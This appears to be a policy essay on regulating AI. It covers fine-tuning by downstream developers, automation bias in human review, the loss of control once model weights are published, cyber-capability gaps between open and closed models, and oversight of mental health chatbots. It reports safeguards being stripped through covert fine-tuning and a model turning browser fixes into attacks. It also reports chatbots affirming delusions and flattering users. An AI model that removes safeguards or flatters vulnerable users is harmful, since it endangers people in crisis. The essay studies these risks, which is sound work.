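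This spares small builders, but the amount of computing a modification uses is a poor measure of how much it matters. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on improvements made to models after their initial training. Most of these raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Removing safeguards is also cheap. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it acted on harmful instructions. Another experiment found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A developer that offers its model through a controlled channel therefore has less control over the model when customers can retrain it through that channel.

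One option Williams and colleagues consider is to put duties directly on the companies that modify models, which they call downstream developers. The rules could require these companies to register, test the modified model and report incidents, and a regulator could act against any that had removed the safeguards. But there are a great many of them. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would burden the smallest companies most, and a company with only API access may be unable to see what damage its changes have done to the model.

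The alternative is to make the original developer limit the risk from other people's modifications. It could watch for customers who fine-tune on weapons data and cut them off, cap the amount of retraining, or vet customers before they retrain the model. Regulators would then have only a few companies to supervise. However, no developer can predict every modification, and one that expects to be punished for its customers' changes may prohibit them. Monitoring could also mean storing private conversations for long periods. Few of these measures would work on a model that people have already downloaded.

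Williams and colleagues recommend duties on the original developer and voluntary guidance. They would place duties directly on people who modify models only if harm from modified models becomes common. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, though it's hard to prove that a modification caused it. The direct duties would apply only to someone who modified a regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had some other reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. That person would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it. A start-up that fine-tuned a model on CVs would probably have none of these duties.

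This is a sensible order, because it reserves the heaviest burden for people who have done something suspicious. Its weakness is that the original developer has discretion to forbid modifications by builders it may compete with. The mildest measure on their list avoids that problem. A developer can leave a safety margin, or "buffer", by assuming in its risk assessment that customers will make the model somewhat more capable. This may delay a release or lead to stronger safeguards, but it doesn't exclude any particular builder.

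### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Article 14 depends on the idea that people who can overrule a system will do so when it is wrong. Some US states rely on the same idea when they require a therapist to sign off on an AI system's recommendations.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. The evidence suggested that people could not provide the oversight these policies required. He argued that the policies therefore made faulty algorithms look acceptable, since officials could point to the person overseeing them. Green was writing about governments, before chatbots were common, but later experiments largely support his doubts about people's ability to oversee algorithms.

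In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations. The CVs were controlled for quality, and names and memberships indicated each candidate's race. Without AI advice, or with advice from an unbiased system, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even those who thought poorly of the advice sometimes followed its bias. Participants were not making real hires, so they may have taken less care than a recruiter would. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found similar results among about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's advice on hiring and lending as a fair one's (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025).

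Training does not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each received 20 hours of instruction in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received only correct advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on average and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the bad advice did harm only in the three cases that contained it, the doctors lost about 28 points on those. The trial was small and used written cases, and it had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better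 on their own.

Results were more encouraging in a broader comparison, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both only where the people were better at the task than the AI. Review is therefore most useful when the reviewer is better at the task than the system, which will become harder to achieve as models improve.

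Vetting the companies that build such tools would not have helped these reviewers, because a vetted company's tool can be biased too. Green proposes a different restriction, under which a public body would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both for public approval before adopting it. This would keep out any tool whose safety depends on reviewers who don't notice its errors. It might also keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist, unless the agency had to compare the two.

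Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a deployer could comply without knowing what share its own reviewers catch. Measuring that share would be fairly easy. Hamburg could add a few deliberately wrong rankings of invented applicants to each month's work and count how many its recruiters overrule.

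## Open-weight models and access that cannot be withdrawn

Hamburg could count its recruiters' errors just as easily if the hiring tool ran on an open-weight model, because people can review an answer whichever computer produced it. But a developer can log use, block accounts or withdraw the model only while the model stays on servers the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses those powers over every copy that people download.

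### What the developer can no longer do

Toh and Jain list the powers that a developer has over a hosted model and loses over each downloaded copy. For the maths tutor, the difference looks like this:

| Power | Tutor runs on the developer's servers | Tutor runs on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer logs requests and looks for unusual patterns | The developer sees nothing |
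| Limit | The developer caps how much each customer can use | The tutor company decides |
| Patch | The developer fixes a weakness for everyone at once | The weakness stays until the company chooses to install a new version |
| Revoke | The developer closes a misuser's account | The developer has no account to close |
| Retire | The developer switches the model off | The copy keeps running, and the company can pass it on |

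The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes these losses as permanent.

Companies that host open-weight models can keep some control over their use. Many businesses rent a model from a host instead of running it themselves, and the host can log requests and turn customers away. Airbnb says in Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that it runs its Chinese models only through approved US providers. But if one host rejects a misuser, that person can run the same model through another host or on a private computer.

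Legal controls have the same weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which Chinese researchers allegedly used for military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it. The European Commission's power to recall a model would also do little about copies on private machines.

The necessity argument's premise therefore holds for open weights, where unrestricted access removes most of the developer's control. A developer that wants to keep this control has to exercise it before release, when deciding whether to publish the weights at all.

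### Why a test of the original does not cover the copies

Before releasing a model, a developer can have it tested for dangerous behaviour. Toh and Jain argue that such a test covers only the version that was tested. Other people then train the model further, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and upload the results, which still more people modify. Nobody has to test these new versions before using them.

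People can remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model. If testers find that a model refuses 99% of requests for malicious software, that figure may be accurate for the original but useless for predicting what a modified copy will do. If someone modifies a hosted model through its developer's retraining service, the developer at least has a chance to notice and withdraw the modified version.

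Testers can partly avoid this problem by measuring what the model can do instead of what it refuses to do. If the model cannot plan a network attack even without safeguards, removing them will not give it that ability. Toh and Jain also want testers to check whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to defeat them. However, further training and better tools can add abilities the original model lacked, so even a thorough test becomes less informative over time.

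This matters little for a weak model, because even the most harmful copy can't do much damage. Toh and Jain therefore object to open weights only for models near the frontier.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights make outside scrutiny much easier. Researchers can study a model's internal workings as well as its answers, and can repeat an experiment years later on the same model. They also don't need permission from a company that may dislike the findings. Despite its warnings, AISI says some of its own safety research depends on access to weights.

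People who run a model themselves also gain privacy. A clinic can summarise patients' notes on its own computers without sending them to a developer. The largest models may need expensive hardware, but smaller ones improve quickly. According to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, models that fit on a consumer graphics processor match the frontier's performance within a year.

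Users can adapt an open model to needs that its developer has no commercial reason to serve. A university in the Faroe Islands, for example, could train one further on Faroese. Companies value this freedom too. In November 2026 a US congressional report described three American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility", according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

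A downloaded copy of a model also protects its user from the developer's later decisions. When OpenAI cut off Project December, the service had only weaker models to fall back on. If a developer did the same today, a service that could switch to current open models would lose less, and one built entirely on a downloaded model would lose nothing.

Open weights reduce dependence on the few companies that sell access to frontier models. This argument has some merit, but users still depend on someone to train the next version, currently often a Chinese company subject to its government's content rules. The economic benefits are also hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, and inferred the benefits largely from research on open-source software and open science.

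### How much harm does a release add?

The marginal-risk test measures how much harm a model's release adds beyond what people could already do with hosted models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. A released model may be useful to criminals without making them more dangerous if they already have something as good.

In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. AISI tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus, a difference that would hardly matter to a serious criminal. The release therefore added little in ability, but Anthropic can detect and cut off a customer who attacks networks, and nobody can do that to someone with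 a private copy of GLM-5.2. AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models.

To see how much this difference in control can matter, take some invented numbers. Each year 1,000 criminals try to break into a company with the help of AI:

- With an older open model, 2% of them succeed, which makes 20 break-ins.
- With a better hosted model, 10% would succeed, but its developer stops nine in ten of them first. That leaves 10 break-ins, so the criminals prefer the older open model.
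- With a new open model as good as the hosted one, 10% succeed and nobody stops them, which makes 100 break-ins.

Of the 100 break-ins that follow the release, 20 would have happened anyway, so the release adds 80. If the hosted model's developer stopped only half of its misusers, 50 break-ins would happen without the release, and the release would add only 50. If someone had already published an equally capable open model, the release would add none. So the better developers control their hosted models, the more harm an equally capable open model adds.

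This harm has to be compared with the benefits. The 80 extra break-ins cost $4 million at $50,000 each. AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that cyber tasks which both models solved reliably cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with the newer Claude Opus 4.6, though real costs may vary. At those prices, users who switched to GLM-5.2 would save $4 million after about 442,000 tasks. This comparison leaves out the value of privacy and research, and the victims may not be the people who save money.

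The test can miss the combined effect of many developers releasing models in turn. If five releases each raise the criminals' success rate by 1.6 percentage points, the rate rises from 2% to 10% in total. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only 16 break-ins, although together they added 80. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what criminals could do at the beginning of the year.

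### US policy since 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied the marginal-risk test to open weights in 2024, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, and it wanted to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

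That was a reasonable answer for the models of 2024, but it depended on the government continuing to monitor. Since then, policy has moved towards promoting American open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed them and, as FedScoop reported, gave their "geostrategic" value as one reason.

In August 2026 the White House showed developers a framework for testing advanced models before release. It is voluntary and applies to closed American models with the strongest cyber abilities. It excludes American open-weight models, although the government may review them later if their abilities improve sharply, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report that relies on US media and unnamed sources. The White House did not plan to publish the framework's text.

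If the report is accurate, the government tests models that their developers could withdraw after release but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The exemption may help American companies compete, but testing before release is most valuable when the release is irreversible. The exemption may have done little harm so far, since the strongest open models are Chinese and a voluntary American test would not cover them.

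Washington's main worry has become dependence on China. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and in August 2026, 60% of its American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures, from the congressional report, exclude companies that run the models on their own machines. Uren supports the report's recommendation that the US build better open models of its own. Reuters reported in November that officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI but had not restricted the Chinese developers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls might still help at particular points, but developers lose control once they publish a model.

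### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting a hosted model does less good if an equally capable open model is about to appear. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open model does now.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
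| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one overall score. In its May estimate, the gap averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so any one model's estimated lag is only approximate.

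AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the long simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulations also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

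AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range, but it uses a different measure, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the gap has widened again. Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. The Decoder reported that it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

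These past lags may be poor predictors of future ones. In April 2026, AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open models will match them after the same lag. AISI also did not test biology or chemistry in this study.

### What a few months are worth

If a developer limits a powerful model to vetted users, people who want to misuse it but are refused access may only have to wait until an open model catches up, which would take about four to seven months based on the cyber estimates. The restriction delays the misuse but probably doesn't prevent it, and some refused users will use a weaker open model in the meantime.

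The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals use, and engineers fix 150 a month. 400 flaws remain after four months, and none after seven. If the engineers never receive the findings, all 1,000 flaws remain when the open model arrives, and the delay has only postponed the risk to hospitals.

Fixing the flaws protects users only if they receive the fixes. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public, but Firefox had not yet sent them to users. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who takes weeks to install updates may therefore lose much of the benefit of the delay.

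Open models can help defenders too. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He is probably right about hospitals, at least until someone else handles their updates. Delangue's argument is stronger for large platforms with skilled security staff.

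The same delay would help less against a new pathogen. Software companies can fix many flaws in six months, but few countries could prepare their hospitals for an epidemic in that time.

### Between a hosted model and a public download

Özcan and colleagues want developers to choose from several levels of openness according to tested risk. Most models could remain open. Those that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value would go through narrower channels:

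- In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop before it publishes the weights.
- With gated downloads, only researchers with checked credentials receive the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already screen researchers in a similar way.
- In a sandbox, researchers experiment with the model in a closed environment and never receive the weights.

Staged release lets a developer learn from early use while it can still change its plans. But misuse of a hosted model may be a poor guide to what people will do once they can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights once it releases them in the last stage.

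Gated downloads preserve much of the scientific benefit for researchers with the right credentials, but an independent researcher or a small-language group might not qualify. The developer also has to trust everyone it admits. If 500 researchers hold the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 39%, and after one leak the gate no longer protects the weights. A sandbox mostly avoids this risk, but its operator can still limit what researchers study or shut the sandbox down. Both arrangements cost money to build and to supervise for as long as they last.

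The greatest difficulty is that developers do not share a standard. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic treated its Claude Opus 4 as potentially able to help with weapons of mass destruction and kept it closed, while DeepSeek had openly released an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous. But one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model without comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to agree on thresholds and test methods. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them.

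The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain to make openness more predictable. Leading US developers would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. If they waited until open models of similar ability existed, each release would add little harm under the marginal-risk test. They would still have to overcome their fear of distillation, in which rivals use the outputs of developers' models to train their own. Whenever a model failed its evaluation, builders who had planned around the schedule would have to wait or use a Chinese model.

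## Mental health chatbots with and without human review

Someone who feels depressed can talk to ChatGPT about it without downloading a model or finding a special app, and it will answer at once, with no clinician reading the reply first. Other services put a person between a similar model and its user, or have someone read the conversations later, so mental health is a good field for comparing kinds of human review.

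### How many people use chatbots for support

HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a survey, published in November 2026, of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Of those surveyed, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support, and 27% had done so in the past month. These recent users were 2.2 times as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. The survey can't show whether the symptoms led people to chatbots or the chatbots made the symptoms worse. Recent users were also more likely to have asked friends and family for advice, but no more likely to have gone to a professional.

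Among people aged 12 to 21 in the US, chatbots are about as common a source of help as counsellors. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, while 19.8% had received counselling. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told nobody.

Opinions of the advice differ widely. In RAND's survey, 92% of users found it helpful, though the researchers warn that chatbots tend to flatter people. NEWSru.co.il's *Более 60% людей используют ИИ для поддержки психического здоровья* reports that nearly half of users were dissatisfied in an AXA and Ipsos survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries. The American public is more sceptical. In the Pew Research Center survey *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), 36% said that chatbots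 hurt people who use them for depression more than they help, 17% said that they help more, and a third were unsure.

Many of these users have no therapist to go to instead. Only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it, according to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). Worldwide, an estimated 60% of people with depression get no formal treatment, according to *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot*.

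Some users are in serious danger. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts these groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, but even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people.

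### Koko: volunteers approve each draft

Koko is a free online service where people in distress exchange messages with anonymous volunteers. In October 2022 it let volunteers use GPT-3 to draft messages, which they could edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received messages that GPT-3 had written at least in part, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). Gizmodo put the number of these messages at 30,000.

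Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced on Twitter in January 2023 that people had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those that volunteers wrote alone. But once people learned that a machine had helped, he wrote, the support "didn't work", because "simulated empathy feels weird". The ratings don't show how good GPT-3 was by itself, since the volunteers chose which drafts to send. They also don't show whether people felt any better a week later, only whether they liked the message.

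Most of the public argument was about consent. Morris told Gizmodo that Koko had explained the bot when people signed up, and that each message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", as Gizmodo Australia also reports. He believed the experiment was exempt from the rules on informed consent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's note, *Mental health startup criticized for AI use*, reports that AI experts thought the setting too sensitive for that. *Hidden use of ChatGPT in online mental health counseling raises ethical concerns* reports that the ethicist Art Caplan said anyone who wanted to set back AI in mental health should start exactly this way.

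The critics had the better case. Labeling a message as AI-assisted is not the same as asking the reader to join an experiment. Volunteer reviewers could correct bad sentences, but they could not consent on the recipient's behalf.

### Therabot: researchers read every message

Researchers at Dartmouth College made Therabot by further training a language model on mental health dialogues that they had selected. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, NEJM AI, March 2025) reports the first randomised trial of such a chatbot. The 210 adults in the trial were recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms and had depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot while the rest stayed on a waiting list.

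Symptoms of depression fell by up to 51% among Therabot's users, according to Landes in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*. Comparing users with people on the waiting list is more informative, because some people recover without treatment. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* reports differences between the two groups of 0.627 to 0.903 standard deviations for the three conditions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Therabot user did better than 73% to 82% of the people on the waiting list.

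The researchers supervised Therabot closely. Moore and colleagues write that the team excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to look for crises, and had clinicians read every message Therabot sent and correct false medical advice. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Many participants wrote late at night, so clinicians must often have reviewed a reply after the participant had read it, when they could limit the damage from a bad message but not always prevent it.

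The trial is good evidence that using a supervised chatbot is better than waiting for people with these conditions, at least over four weeks. It can't show how much of the benefit depended on supervision, because nobody used Therabot without supervision. Jacobson warned that the results do not validate commercial therapy apps, and Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health care fully on its own.

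### Stockholm: a psychologist who changed nothing

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of a nine-week online course for adults with social anxiety. The course used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and face feared situations. Participants in four of the six groups received weekly written feedback on their homework. OpenAI's models drafted the feedback for 88 of them, and a licensed psychologist read each draft before it was sent. Human therapists wrote the feedback for another 88. The researchers misled half of each set about who had written the feedback, to separate its effect from the effect of people's beliefs about who wrote it. The fifth group took the course without feedback, and the sixth was put on a waiting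 list.

People with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, on a scale from 0 to 68 where the average participant began at about 40. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. Hlynsson and colleagues had decided to count AI feedback as no worse than human feedback only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points, and they could not. They had planned for 480 participants but stopped at 263, and barely half of those receiving feedback completed the final questionnaire.

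The psychologist altered none of the AI's messages, so review did not change what any patient in this trial read. Review may still be useful for catching the one message in a thousand that could do serious harm. The 88 patients received at most 792 messages in nine weeks, and even 792 without a mistake would be statistically compatible with a true rate of one mistake in 264. The psychologist may also have missed something. The experiments with doctors and recruiters showed that people often accept a machine's bad advice, and nobody planted errors in the Swedish drafts to test for this.

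The group that received no feedback did about as well as the groups that did. This comparison is rough because only 20 of that group's 44 members completed the final questionnaire. Still, every group that took the course improved far more than the people who waited. The benefit may have come mostly from the course rather than the messages, whoever wrote them.

### Reading only some of the conversations

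A psychologist can approve one message per patient per week, but not every message in a live chat at two in the morning. Services that offer live chat therefore use a second program to decide when a person should review the conversation.

Kai, a commercial chatbot, alerts a specialist on its support team if it detects an acute crisis, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-терапевт в кармане*. An Israeli trial assigned 995 distressed students to Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list for three months. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports that Kai's users ended 2.17 points lower than the therapy group on a 21-point anxiety scale and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list. These differences are almost the same, so the group therapy barely reduced anxiety compared with waiting, and Kai's advantage over it is less impressive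 than it sounds. Kai's advantage for depression was no longer significant after statistical adjustment. Like Therabot's trial, this one excluded people with suicidal thoughts.

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a system. Most of the people who wrote it work for Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists. The company's AI coach talks with clients between sessions and had held 352,649 conversations by the time of the paper. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, adjust treatment or handle a crisis. A second model checks each client message as it arrives. If it detects a serious danger, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and alerts the client's own therapist, who decides whether the coach may resume. Clinicians later read a selection of conversations, starting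 with those that triggered safety alerts. They take more of the long and badly rated ones and add a random sample of the rest.

Scult and colleagues argue that this is safer than having a clinician approve everything. Even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour, and reviewing gets duller as the AI improves and makes fewer errors. Their argument fits the other evidence on human checking. The workload is a weaker objection to human review. At an assumed five minutes each, reading all the conversations afterwards would take about 29,000 hours, or little more than one hour for each of the company's 25,000 clinicians. The greater problem is that a tired reader may miss a dangerous conversation or reach it too late.

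Clinicians who read a selection of conversations found that the safety model was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis lines unnecessarily, and engineers adjusted it. They also found that the coach took clients' side in quarrels instead of helping them think about their own part. But evidence that the coach benefits clients is limited. Another model classified clients' language as more hopeful by the end in 61.9% of conversations, and there is no comparison with clients who had no coach.

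### Tests with nobody checking

Moore and colleagues studied how models behave when no human checks them. They drew standards for therapists from ten clinical guidelines and therapy manuals, such as not stigmatising patients and not going along with delusions. They then ran two experiments, using instructions meant to make the models behave as well as possible.

In the first test, the models read short descriptions of people with a mental illness and answered questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75% of the time. These results are only suggestive, because a model's survey answers may not predict how it treats a patient.

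The second experiment had more troubling results. The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote ten messages showing signs of suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a yes-or-no test for the reply to each. When a user claimed to be dead, for example, an appropriate reply had to say that the person was probably alive. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while every model did so less than 80% of the time. GPT-4o responded appropriately to delusions about 45% of the time. The models did better on suicidal thoughts, at about 80%, but some of their failures could have contributed to harm.

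Five publicly available therapy bots did worse, replying appropriately about 50% of the time overall. Noni, from the support platform 7 Cups, did worst at about 40%, and responded to the user who claimed to be dead as if the claim were true. Each bot received only ten messages, so the ranking is uncertain. The test messages also arrived abruptly, and the general models date from 2024 or earlier.

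Developers have since improved their models. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims 65% to 80% fewer substandard replies. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of replies that followed its rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. If the same 9% failure rate applied to the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent each week, about 108,000 of them would get a substandard reply. The real number could be much lower, because the test questions may be harder than ordinary conversations, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

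SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that a later review of 119 papers, published in npj Digital Medicine in August 2026, listed 22 kinds of harm but found that their frequency remains unclear.

### Whose chatbots do the harm?

Failures have appeared both in third-party applications and in developers' own products. Moore and colleagues found them in Noni and in GPT-4o. They also describe the case of Sewell Setzer III, a young teenager who died by suicide in February 2024 after talking to a chatbot on Character.ai, a platform with its own fine-tuned models. Another family alleges that ChatGPT itself guided their teenager towards suicide. These accounts don't prove what caused the deaths, but neither company had built its chatbot on another developer's model through an API.

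Closing a developer's API to therapy apps would therefore not change the most widely used chatbots. It might remove some poor products, but Moore and colleagues say that therapy bots arguably already break developers' usage policies, which companies rarely enforce because they could lose users. One bot on Character.ai called itself a "Licensed CBT Therapist" and had held nearly 20 million chats.

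Closing the API would also remove careful products. The Swedish researchers ran OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so a strict ban on therapeutic uses would have stopped their trial. Limbic, a British and American supplier of clinical AI, adds its own reasoning software to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Clinicians who did not know which system they were rating scored the combination 43% higher for CBT skill than the same models alone, according to the company's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. The release advertises a published study, and a high score for technique does not show that patients recover. Still, the result is consistent with *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026), which reports that an unaided chatbot showed remarkable empathy but struggled to adapt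 CBT techniques to the person.

Purpose-built tools may also be better at keeping people engaged. In *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 45 students practised mindfulness with a tool designed for it, a general chatbot or a plain web page. Students kept up their practice in 71% of weeks with the purpose-built tool, 42% with the chatbot and 53% with the web page. The trial was too small to establish much, and Ye and colleagues claim no clinical benefit.

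Therabot and Kai differ from Noni in that researchers tested them on patients and someone was ready to step in. A company can call its product a therapist without either safeguard, and users have no easy way to tell.

### The argument for restriction

People who seek help from a chatbot are more likely than others to be ill, and some are in no state to judge its reply. Someone with a delusion needs to hear disagreement, and Moore and colleagues found that the models were weakest at this. The encouraging trials excluded such people, so they provide little evidence about them. Trials of Therabot and Kai found benefits for patients at lower risk, but the worst reported harms involve patients at higher risk, so good trial results don't resolve the concern about suicide.

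A therapist must train, hold a licence and answer for mistakes. In 2025, Moore and colleagues described US therapy chatbots as unregulated by comparison, though several states have since restricted or banned them.

Another danger is that nobody notices a crisis in time. Grow Therapy can alert a client's therapist, but ChatGPT usually has nobody to alert, and most of the young people in RAND's survey had told no one that they used a chatbot. Human review is hard to add at ChatGPT's scale. If software flagged 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal intent and 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 9 million of 800 million users each week, nearly 8 million of whom had shown no such sign. Spending five minutes reading each flagged user's conversations would take some 19,000 full-time reviewers.

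This is a strong argument for better safeguards but a weaker one for limiting who may build on a model, because the problem is greatest in general assistants that need no outside builder. OpenAI has tried measures that don't restrict who can use its models. In September 2025 it began sending conversations that show acute distress to models that follow its safety rules more reliably, and was planning to let people name a trusted contact, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

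### The argument for access

For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no care. Nearly 75% of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment, according to ScienceBlog. A waiting list is the fair comparison for them, and both Therabot and Kai did better than a waiting list. But the Swedish trial suggests a cheaper alternative, at least for social anxiety, because its online course worked about as well with no feedback from anyone.

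AI can also help existing therapists treat more patients. In online CBT, a therapist spends about 20 minutes a week writing feedback for each patient, which allows for three patients an hour. If approving an AI's draft took five minutes, the same therapist could treat twelve. The leader of the Swedish trial, Per Carlbring, wants to test this next, according to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026).

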